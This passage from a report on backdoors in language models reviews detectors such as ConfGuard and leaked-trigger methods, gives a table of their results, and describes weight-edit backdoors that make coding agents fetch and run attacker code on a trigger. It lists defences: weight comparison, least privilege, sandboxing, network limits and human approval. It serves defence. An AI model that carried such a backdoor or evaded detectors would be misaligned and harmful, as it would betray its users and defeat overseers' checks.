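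ConfGuard also depends on the backdoor producing a fixed piece of text. All the backdoors in the tests did so, with outputs such as a web link or a command. The detector would miss a backdoor without fixed wording, such as one that makes the model write insecure code.

### No tests on shared training

None of these detectors was tested on a backdoor that a minority of participants had planted during shared training. The researchers poisoned all but two of the models in the table themselves, and Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded those two already poisoned.

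| Method | Access | Tested on | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked triggers (Bullwinkel and colleagues), fixed phrase | Model files | 41 models | 36 | None in 13 clean models |
| Leaked triggers, insecure code | Model files | 6 models | 5 | Not reported |
| Trying tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | The model and the feared behaviour | 28 combinations of model and backdoor | Trigger ranked first in 14 | Many jailbreaks |
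| ConfGuard | Probability of each chosen token | 3 models, 5 kinds of trigger | 94–99.8% of poisoned answers | 1.4–18.6% of normal answers |

The closest exception is CHORUS, Biswas and colleagues' defence for shared adapters. But it works during training and needs a clean adapter to compare against, which someone who downloads the finished model may not have.

The other detectors' performance is hard to predict. When participants average their updates, the final model may memorise the poisoned examples less strongly, which would weaken the leak that Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on. Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline attacker trained the model to answer harmful requests in general, so ConfGuard would have had no fixed phrase to detect. An attacker who knows how a detector works may also be able to train a model to evade it, and some backdoors are provably undetectable.

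### When the model can run commands

A missed backdoor does more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent can act on the attacker's instructions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs no training. Someone with access to the stored weights can create it by changing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of a network. In an example from *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), a change of date makes an AI agent download the attacker's code in the middle of a routine task and run it with whatever permissions the agent already has. The same model can pass standard safety tests. Microsoft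 had not seen real attackers use the method.

Such edits change a few weights a lot, unlike normal fine-tuning, which makes small changes to many weights. Advanced AI agents could spot these edits when asked to inspect the weights, but reliable detection requires comparing them with the original weights. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to come from, before deployment and after each update.

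If the organisers of a joint training run published a trustworthy copy or fingerprint of the finished model, comparing the weights against it can reveal whether someone altered them after training ended. The comparison is less useful against a dishonest participant in the training, because no clean version of the finished model exists. A backdoor learned through training may also be spread over as many weights as everything else the model learned.

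Since no test can guarantee that a model is clean, Microsoft also advises limiting what an agent can do. As Pogorelec reports, users should

- give the agent only the permissions it needs
- run the code it writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment
- restrict its connections to outside networks
- require human approval for risky actions, such as running commands or changing permissions.

These limits work even when nobody knows the trigger, and they would have hindered several of the attacks on agents. Hu and colleagues' agent had to download a script from the attacker's server, and Pallakonda and colleagues' agent had to send login details to an attacker's server. A network rule that allows only approved addresses would have blocked both, unless the attacker could use an approved address. An agent without access to the login details could not have sent them.

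Human approval is less dependable, because someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day may also approve a harmful one. Permissions also do little against a model that writes insecure code or gives wrong medical advice, since the harm is in the answer the user asked for.
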